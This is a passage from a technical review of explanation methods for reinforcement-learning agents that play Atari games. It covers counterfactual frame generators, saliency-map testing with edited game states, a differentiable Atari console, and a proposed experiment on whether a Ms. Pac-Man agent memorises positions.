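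The generator never receives the altered embedding. In Space Invaders, it receives only six action probabilities from the agent. It has learned from past frames which arrangements of aliens, shots and barriers tend to accompany which probabilities, and it redraws the scene to match. It may therefore change objects that often appear when the agent takes an action but don't cause it, as well as objects that do.

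Olson and colleagues also tried decoding the embedding directly. A generator trained on z alone reconstructed real frames accurately, but the frames it generated from altered embeddings were quite unrealistic. Images decoded from the i-DQN's keys may have the same problem, because its decoder never trained on those keys either. In another variant, they skipped the search through the embedding and just raised the probability of a′ slightly above that of the original action. The images were as good as those of the full method, so the search seems to add little to them.

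Some generated frames were clearly wrong. One from Seaquest contained two submarines, which never happens in the game. Shots in Space Invaders sometimes vanished, even though the training ignored pixel errors of up to about two brightness levels out of 255 to keep the background from outweighing small objects.

### How real the frames look

To measure realism, Olson and colleagues had 30 people who were not machine learning experts play Space Invaders for five minutes. The participants then rated 30 frames, ten from each source, on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real).

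| Source of the frames | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Reduced version, which decodes the embedding directly | 1.93 |
| Full method | 4.00 |
| Real game | 4.97 |

The full method closed about two thirds of the gap in realism between the reduced version and the real game. Its frames still differed from real ones by almost a whole point on a six-point scale, which is noticeable. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they were equally realistic.

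In the 2019 study, participants also rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a higher self-rating doesn't show that someone understands the agent better.

### The agent that could not see its cannon

The 2021 study used a task with a known answer. Olson and colleagues trained a second Space Invaders agent while masking the part of the screen containing the player's laser cannon, which they call the ship. They then asked people to identify which of two agents was faulty and what the faulty agent could not see.

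Finding a suitable fault took several attempts. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were anyway. An agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers, which made the fault obvious. Agents that could not see the aliens never learned to play well. The agent that could not see its own cannon took 160 million game steps to reach almost the same score as the normal agent, and people could not spot the fault just by watching it play.

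In the study, 60 people who were not machine learning experts played the game, watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. They then examined 20 explanations, ten per agent, each with the original frame, the altered frame and a highlighted map of the differences. For each explanation, they ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a summary of their ticks and answered again.

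Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw real frames from a store of 25 million. These were the frames with embeddings closest to the original frame's, among those where the agent had acted differently.

| | Generated frames | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent before the explanations | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Picked the faulty agent afterwards | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
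| Named the fault before the explanations | 0% | 0% |
| Named the fault afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Guessing both answers would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the real frames were almost useless. The nearest real frame often differed in many ways at once, and sometimes showed the cannon in a new place. The rise from 17 to 27 is still convincing, but the paper's p-value of 10⁻⁹ for it is far too small. An ordinary chi-square test on these counts gives about 0.004.

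The generated frames helped because the cannon never moved in those generated for the faulty agent. This is a result of the training, which lets the encoder keep the cannon's position in E(s) if it does not predict the agent's actions. The generator then copies the position unchanged. The position does predict the normal agent's actions, so the encoder has to drop it, and the generator sometimes draws the cannon elsewhere.

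Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the faulty agent, which makes the changes in its frames larger. The larger changes can't explain why the cannon stayed still, but they may have helped people tell the two agents apart.

This is the best evidence that such images can reveal something true about an agent, but a completely invisible object is an easy case. In Pong, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are correlated, so both would probably help predict the agent's action even if the agent used only one. The generator might then move both.

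### Does the new frame change the action?

If a counterfactual state is correct, the agent should take the new action when it receives the frame. The method is trained without checking this. Huber and colleagues tested it and compared the method with their own, GANterfactual-RL.

They treat the problem as translation between groups of images, like turning pictures of horses into zebras. Each group contains the frames on which the agent takes one particular action. A single generator G receives a frame s and a target action a′ and draws the new frame G(s, a′). A discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The generator has to fool it on the first task and make it predict a′ on the second. To discourage needless changes, the generator must also be able to undo its work, with a penalty of

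‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

where a is the original action and the bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The method needs no access to the agent's network, only a record of its actions.

The main measure is *validity*, the share of generated frames on which the agent takes the target action. *Sparsity* is the share of pixel values that stay exactly the same. The table also lists the validity expected if the agent's action were unrelated to the target and the targets were spread evenly over the actions.

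| Agent | Validity expected by chance | Validity, Olson's method | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson's method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual reward | 20% | 28% | 59% | 33% | 73% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 20% | 49% | 32% | 70% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 20% | 20% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 17% | 18% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
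| Space Invaders, blind to its cannon | 17% | 17% | 53% | 94% | 96% |

In four of the five cases, the older method performs at about chance level. The agent is no more likely to move right when it receives the method's frames, even though they may seem to explain why it would. The same method left the blind agent's cannon unchanged, so it can correctly identify which object an agent ignores but still fail to show what would change the agent's action.

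GANterfactual-RL does much better, partly because it was trained on cleaned and balanced frames. Without them, its validity for the first Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%. GANterfactual-RL also leaves the blind agent's cannon in place.

The test may underestimate both methods. The agents take four successive frames as input but the generators produce only one, so Huber and colleagues repeated it four times, which gave the agent a scene in which nothing moved. Repeating real frames in the same way would show how often the repetition alone changes the agent's action.

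A valid frame can still mislead viewers because, as Olson and colleagues point out, changes too faint to see can alter an agent's action. For the Pac-Man agent with the usual reward, GANterfactual-RL changed 27% of the pixel values, by an average of only about three levels out of 255. A viewer may notice that a ghost has disappeared and take that as the reason for the new action, when faint changes elsewhere were responsible. Removing only the ghost from the original frame would show whether its disappearance was enough to change the action.

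These methods therefore reduce, but do not eliminate, the difference between what an image shows and what drives the agent. The generator determines which plausible changes appear in the image, and even with the better method, for most of the agents, about half of the new frames do not produce the action they are supposed to explain.

### What people learned from the frames

Huber and colleagues also tested whether counterfactual states help people understand an agent's strategy, using the three Pac-Man agents from the table. For each agent, participants saw five important moments and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only the original frames, and the other two groups each also saw frames from one of the methods.

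| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With frames from Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With frames from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The researchers had expected the older method to do more harm than good, but its group also did better than the first group. Frames that rarely change the agent's action can apparently still draw attention to relevant objects.

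The advantage of GANterfactual-RL is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each group began with 30 people, who could be excluded for not looking at any of the counterfactual states, among other reasons. That rule could not apply to the first group, so its less attentive members stayed in. The study also took its correct answers from the rewards used in training instead of measuring what each agent responded to. It therefore shows that the frames helped people guess an agent's goal, which is slightly different from showing that the frames were accurate.

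Participants then had to choose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The counterfactual states made no significant difference to these choices. Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to choose well, because the agent trained to survive lasted about nine times as long as the one with the usual reward but scored less than half as many points. The frames also didn't make people more satisfied with the explanations, and some complained about visual flaws.

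In the user study of *ACTER* (2024), participants saw crashes from a simulated motorway together with alternative sequences of actions. The alternatives did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

### Better generators and exact edits

There has been little work on counterfactual states for agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that use them, and reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man example in which the player's character is missing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual states have been applied only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari.

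Diffusion models have become a leading way to make counterfactual images for image classifiers. *FiRe* (2026) attributes this to how well they model real images, and describes two approaches. DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer the diffusion model as it removes noise. ACE first finds a change that makes the classifier mislabel the image, then uses the diffusion model to make that change look meaningful.

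Either approach could in principle use an agent's action probabilities instead of a classifier's output. The agent would then respond to the image during the search, which doesn't happen in Olson's method. The frames would probably also have fewer visible flaws. But the diffusion model could still add a realistic ghost that has no effect on the agent, and people would have less reason to doubt it.

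*Look Back* (2026) trains a diffusion model on Chrome Dino, a browser game, to generate what would have happened after another action while keeping the chance events the same. Its purpose is to train better agents, not to explain them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a world model to show what a user had expected to happen. Such images can show what would have happened if the agent had jumped, but they can't show what would have led it to choose that action.

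In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent without using a generator. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft built from a fixed set of tiles. In Crafter, changing one tile or one item in the player's inventory leaves everything else unchanged.

In Crafter, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. To test whether the agent's estimate of future reward reflected this rule, Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each situation, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both had the highest estimate 95.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Extra items usually lower the estimate, because they indicate that the agent has already collected many of the game's rewards, so the result is unlikely to come from the pickaxe alone.

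We know which change affected the agent's estimate in this experiment. However, the agent received a list of tiles and items instead of pixels, so the experiment did not involve visual features. Exact edits also test only changes that someone has already thought of, while a generator can suggest new ones.

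## How can a claim read off a reconstruction be tested?

A reconstruction can suggest what an agent responds to, and researchers can test the suggestion by changing the game. They first need to state it as a claim specific enough to be wrong. "The agent memorises positions" is too vague, because almost any route through a maze could count as an example. A better claim is "At this junction the agent will go right even if all the nearby pellets are on the left", which would be false if researchers moved the pellets to the left and the agent followed them.

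### From a picture to a prediction

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, worked out this step for saliency maps (heat maps of influential pixels). Of the 90 papers they examined, 11 used such maps as evidence, and these made 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the papers treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

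Only three claims came with further evidence. Annasamy and Sycara provided it for two, with the extra pellet and the inverted triangle, and Rupprecht and colleagues provided it for their Seaquest prediction.

Some of the claims were impossible to test as worded. According to one, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would show otherwise. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

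concept X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned representation R ⇒ the agent shows behaviour B

A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. In the fixed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The last part makes the claim testable, since anyone can watch where the ball goes.

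### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Making a saliency map is already a kind of experiment, because most methods blur or cover part of the frame and measure how the output changes. But the game could never display the altered frame, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues distinguish altering the frame from two ways of changing the game itself.

| Type of change | What it alters | Example |
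|---|---|---|
| Distortion | pixels only | blurring a patch of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | the game, but not the concept under test | mirroring the Breakout wall |
| Fat-hand | the game, and the concept under test by accident | moving the player somewhere else |

To make semantics-preserving changes, they used *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), a set of rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that let a researcher pause a game, edit its state and resume it. The versions are not exact copies, but agents trained on the Breakout and Amidar versions scored and ranked much like agents trained on the originals.

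### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and made three kinds of saliency map for each test.

One test in Breakout slid the wall sideways, moving the tunnel with it. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, it became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not mirror the original pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depended on its position.

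This result is about the map and doesn't show whether an agent aims at tunnels. Tosch and colleagues tested that behaviour with a PPO agent. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and a few bricks to the left of it fairly quickly. The rest took about equally long. The agent hit the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

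An earlier analysis of saliency maps described a Breakout agent as entering a "tunneling mode". The later tests used a different agent, so they don't refute that description, but they show how much one must assume to accept it.

Amidar is a maze game where the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, these changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died sooner. The score stayed about as salient as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.29 for any of the three kinds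 of saliency map, so changes in saliency accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in reward changes.

The agent's play thus depended on digits that a human player can ignore, so we can't safely assume that the score in a decoded Ms. Pac-Man screen has no effect on the agent. But the Amidar result doesn't prove that the agent used the score as a guide. Training never included a score of 3,000 at the start of a game, and this unfamiliar input may have disrupted the network's features in some unrelated way.

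The third test checked an impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. In maps made by blurring, data from ordinary play gave this some support, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varies with distance during play, such as the player's location, may have produced the original pattern.

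Again, the behaviour needs its own test. Amidar's enemies appear to follow fixed loops, so Tosch and colleagues replaced the loops with other rules, including random turns and chasing the player on sight, and started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first because it used up its jumps, which let the player get past an enemy. If Tosch and colleagues had missed this, they might have concluded that the agent had mostly learned to avoid enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops it had trained on. They inferred that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

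Such tests can also reveal an agent's strengths. When Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, the agent coped with most of them, including many it had probably never met in training.

### Which lessons apply to decoded images

A saliency map implies that changing the pixels it highlights would change the agent's output, whereas a reconstruction implies only that a decoder can recover the details shown from the embedding.

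A claim about a reconstruction can take the same fixed form as a claim about a saliency map, with "X is salient" replaced by "X appears in the image". It can also be tested the same way, by editing the game's state and watching what the agent does. Both matter more for reconstructions, because a decoder doesn't use the agent's output at all, whereas a saliency map at least measures an effect on it.

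When Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps, they expected the tunnel to remain salient when it moved. This criterion does not work for reconstructions. A good reconstruction should change when the game changes, so if the tunnel appears in its new place, that shows only that the embedding contains the tunnel's position. The criterion makes no sense for an image decoded from an i-DQN key, because that image is the same whatever is on the screen. In that case, an edit to the screen can test only the behaviour that someone has predicted from the image.

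Their survey figures don't apply here either, because they describe how researchers used saliency maps up to 2019. However, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reviews more recent surveys and reports that the field still lacks objective ways to check explanations against an agent's real mechanism.

### Planting the answer

One way to test such a claim is to build an agent whose mechanism is known in advance. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained networks to copy a strong expert agent. They added a few hint pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action, so a network could copy the expert by using these pixels. They trained control agents in the same way but with random hint pixels, so these agents had to use the game itself.

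After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. They then made saliency maps by blurring a small patch around each point and computing

½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π gives the network's action scores before the softmax. In all three games, the maps clearly separated the agents that relied on the hint from the controls. The maps also helped 31 students who compared a pair of Breakout agents. The share who correctly judged the control agent's strategy to be more robust rose from 35.5% with video alone to 58.1% with the maps.

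The same agents would make a good test for a decoder because we already know which kind depended on the hint, so the decoder's errors would be easy to count. Greydanus and colleagues did not use them for that. A researcher would freeze both kinds of agent and train identical decoders on their embeddings. If the hint appeared in the images from both, the decoder would be showing something that was no use to the control agent. If the hint were missing from both, the decoder would have left out the one thing the other agent depended on, perhaps because a few pixels barely affect the reconstruction loss.

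A planted hint is an easy case, as was the agent that could not see its own cannon. The hint stays in one place and contains the whole answer, while a memorised route through a maze has no single location on the screen. A harder test could make the hint correct only 80% of the time, giving the agent a reason to use both the hint and the game.

Finding the right region also doesn't explain how the agent uses it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on that set of altered games, discusses Pong agents whose saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles. The agents follow the opponent's paddle, but a viewer would naturally conclude from the maps that they follow the ball.

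### A fully known console

Maier and colleagues have made the game's side of the problem completely transparent. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software twice, in two programming languages, and compared both versions with the emulator that DeepMind released alongside its deep Q-network. On all 64 games they tested, the 128 bytes of memory and every pixel matched on every frame of a fixed series of actions. (One version is called JAXTARI. It is unrelated to JAXtari, for which Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the rules of each game. The new console runs the original game programs.)

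The new versions can also compute gradients, which measure how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. An ordinary console gives no useful gradients, because its logic works in whole numbers and jumps from one value to the next. Maier and colleagues pair each exact ("hard") value with a smooth ("soft") approximation and compute

soft + stop(hard − soft)

The two soft terms cancel, so the result is exactly the hard value and the game runs unchanged. But "stop" makes the gradient calculation treat the bracket as a constant, so the gradient is that of the smooth approximation, which substitutes for a gradient the real machine doesn't have.

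In Space Invaders, we know that the joystick moves the player's cannon, so we can check explanations against that fact. The cannon's position is a whole-number column, so a simple gradient from the joystick to the screen is exactly zero, and a heat map based on it would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect on the picture. Using a smooth stand-in for the position gave the right explanation. The entire gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon, and working backwards from a move to the right gave +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and zero for up and down.

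None of this shows how an agent works. Maier and colleagues say they did not study a trained agent and that their gradients explain the machine, not a policy. If someone connected the i-DQN to this console, they could trace every pixel back to the game's memory, but they would still have no labels for the 256 numbers in the agent's embedding.

The console could still sharpen questions about an agent. Let m be a quantity in memory, such as the cannon's position, and let xₚ be the brightness of pixel p. The effect of m on a Q-value is then

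dQ/dm = Σₚ (∂Q/∂xₚ)(∂xₚ/∂m)

The first factor comes from the agent's network and the second from the console. The result would describe sensitivity to an object's position, which is easier to interpret than sensitivity to separate pixels. But objects move by whole pixels, so it is safer to move the object in the game and recompute the Q-value. With an exact console, a researcher can also run two copies of a game from the same state and confirm that they differ only in the intended way.

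### A proposed test for memorised positions

The following design is a proposal, not an experiment that anyone has reported. It tests the claim that Annasamy and Sycara read off the yellow blobs, that the agent has memorised Ms. Pac-Man's positions. In the fixed form, the claim is:

a blob marks a junction in the image for an action ⇒ the agent has linked that place to that action ⇒ it takes that action there, wherever the pellets are

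Two other explanations also fit the images. The agent may have learned a general rule of heading for nearby pellets, which happen to lie in the same direction on its usual route. Or it may have memorised whole screens, in which case any unfamiliar detail could change its choice. The original claim and these two alternatives lead to different predictions for three versions of the same moment.

| Version of the junction | Memorised positions | Rule about nearby pellets | Memorised whole screens |
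|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | usual corridor | usual corridor | usual corridor |
| Pellets removed from the usual corridor, but not from the other | usual corridor | other corridor | unpredictable |
| Same number of pellets removed far away | usual corridor | usual corridor | unpredictable |

The last version, the matched control, changes as many pixels as the second but gives Ms. Pac-Man no good reason to turn.

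The i-DQN needs retraining with a range of values that fits the game's rewards, to rule out the ceiling of 25 as the reason it ignores a pellet.

Someone who has never watched the agent play marks the blobs that fall on junctions and writes down the action for each, so that knowledge of the agent's habits can't influence the predictions. Trying each action in a saved game shows which corridor it leads into, which isn't obvious for diagonal actions such as down-left.

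The researcher saves the game whenever Ms. Pac-Man reaches a marked junction with pellets in both corridors and no ghost nearby. An edit at the last moment would appear in only one of the network's four input frames, so the researcher goes back several steps, removes the pellets, and replays the same moves up to the junction. The researcher must exclude any case where something other than the pellets differs in memory afterwards.

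Editing pellets should be feasible. The larger HackAtari collection of Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) already includes a Ms. Pac-Man game with only 15 pellets left and another in which pellets appear one at a time. But an edit can fail without warning. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and it overwrites any change to one of them on the next step.

A failure means little unless a similar network could have passed, so the test needs a comparison agent. The 2024 HackAtari paper offers a partial example. A PPO agent's Ms. Pac-Man score fell from 2,312 to 456 in a different maze, but an agent trained in that second maze scored 2,228 there, so the network was able to learn it. However, the second agent may have memorised its maze just as the first did, so its score doesn't show that such a network can learn a general rule. For this design, the comparison agent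 should have the same network as the i-DQN and train on random arrangements of pellets, with the test arrangements held back.

**Measuring the effect.** Let N be the share of cases in which the agent switches to the other corridor after the nearby change, and F the share in which it does so after the faraway change. The main result is

D = N − F

A reliable rule about nearby pellets would make D close to 1. Memorised positions would make both N and F close to 0. Memorised whole screens could raise both, leaving D small.

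Even if the agent has memorised positions, the blobs might not be good evidence of it. A random-encoder control would test this using a second i-DQN whose encoder stays at its starting weights. Only its keys and a decoder would be trained, on the first agent's recorded games. If the second i-DQN's images predicted the first agent's moves as well as the first agent's own images do, the blobs would not depend on anything the first agent's encoder had learned.

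A shuffled-key control would keep the original images but reassign their actions at random, say 999 times. The true labels should predict which corridors the agent takes better than at least 95% of the shuffled sets do. Each corridor direction should count equally in the score, so that labels can't score well just by predicting the direction the agent takes most often.

**Enough games.** Moments from the same game resemble each other, so the safest approach is to compute D for each game and then average over games. With n games and a standard deviation of s between them, the 95% interval is roughly

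D ± 1.96 s/√n

If s were 0.3, five games (the number used for the i-DQN's agreement scores) would give a margin of about ±0.26, and 139 games would give ±0.05. A small pilot would give a better estimate of s. The games also have to differ from one another, so the test needs sticky actions. Training several agents from different random starts would show whether the result holds for more than one agent. Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents for each learning algorithm.

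The researchers should set the thresholds for rejecting or keeping the claim before running the test. They could reasonably reject the claim of memorised positions if the whole interval for D lay above 0.5, since the agent would then be following the pellets in most cases. The claim would survive if the whole interval lay below 0.1, F was also low, and the comparison agent's D was above 0.5. If the comparison agent also failed to follow the pellets, the test would be inconclusive, because the changes might be too strange for any network of this kind to handle.

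If the claim survived, researchers could compare embeddings with and without the nearby pellets, then remove the corresponding directions. This could help show whether the encoder or the later layers were responsible.

If the agent ignored the pellets and the true labels did no better than the shuffled ones, it might still have memorised positions, but the blobs would not have shown which ones.
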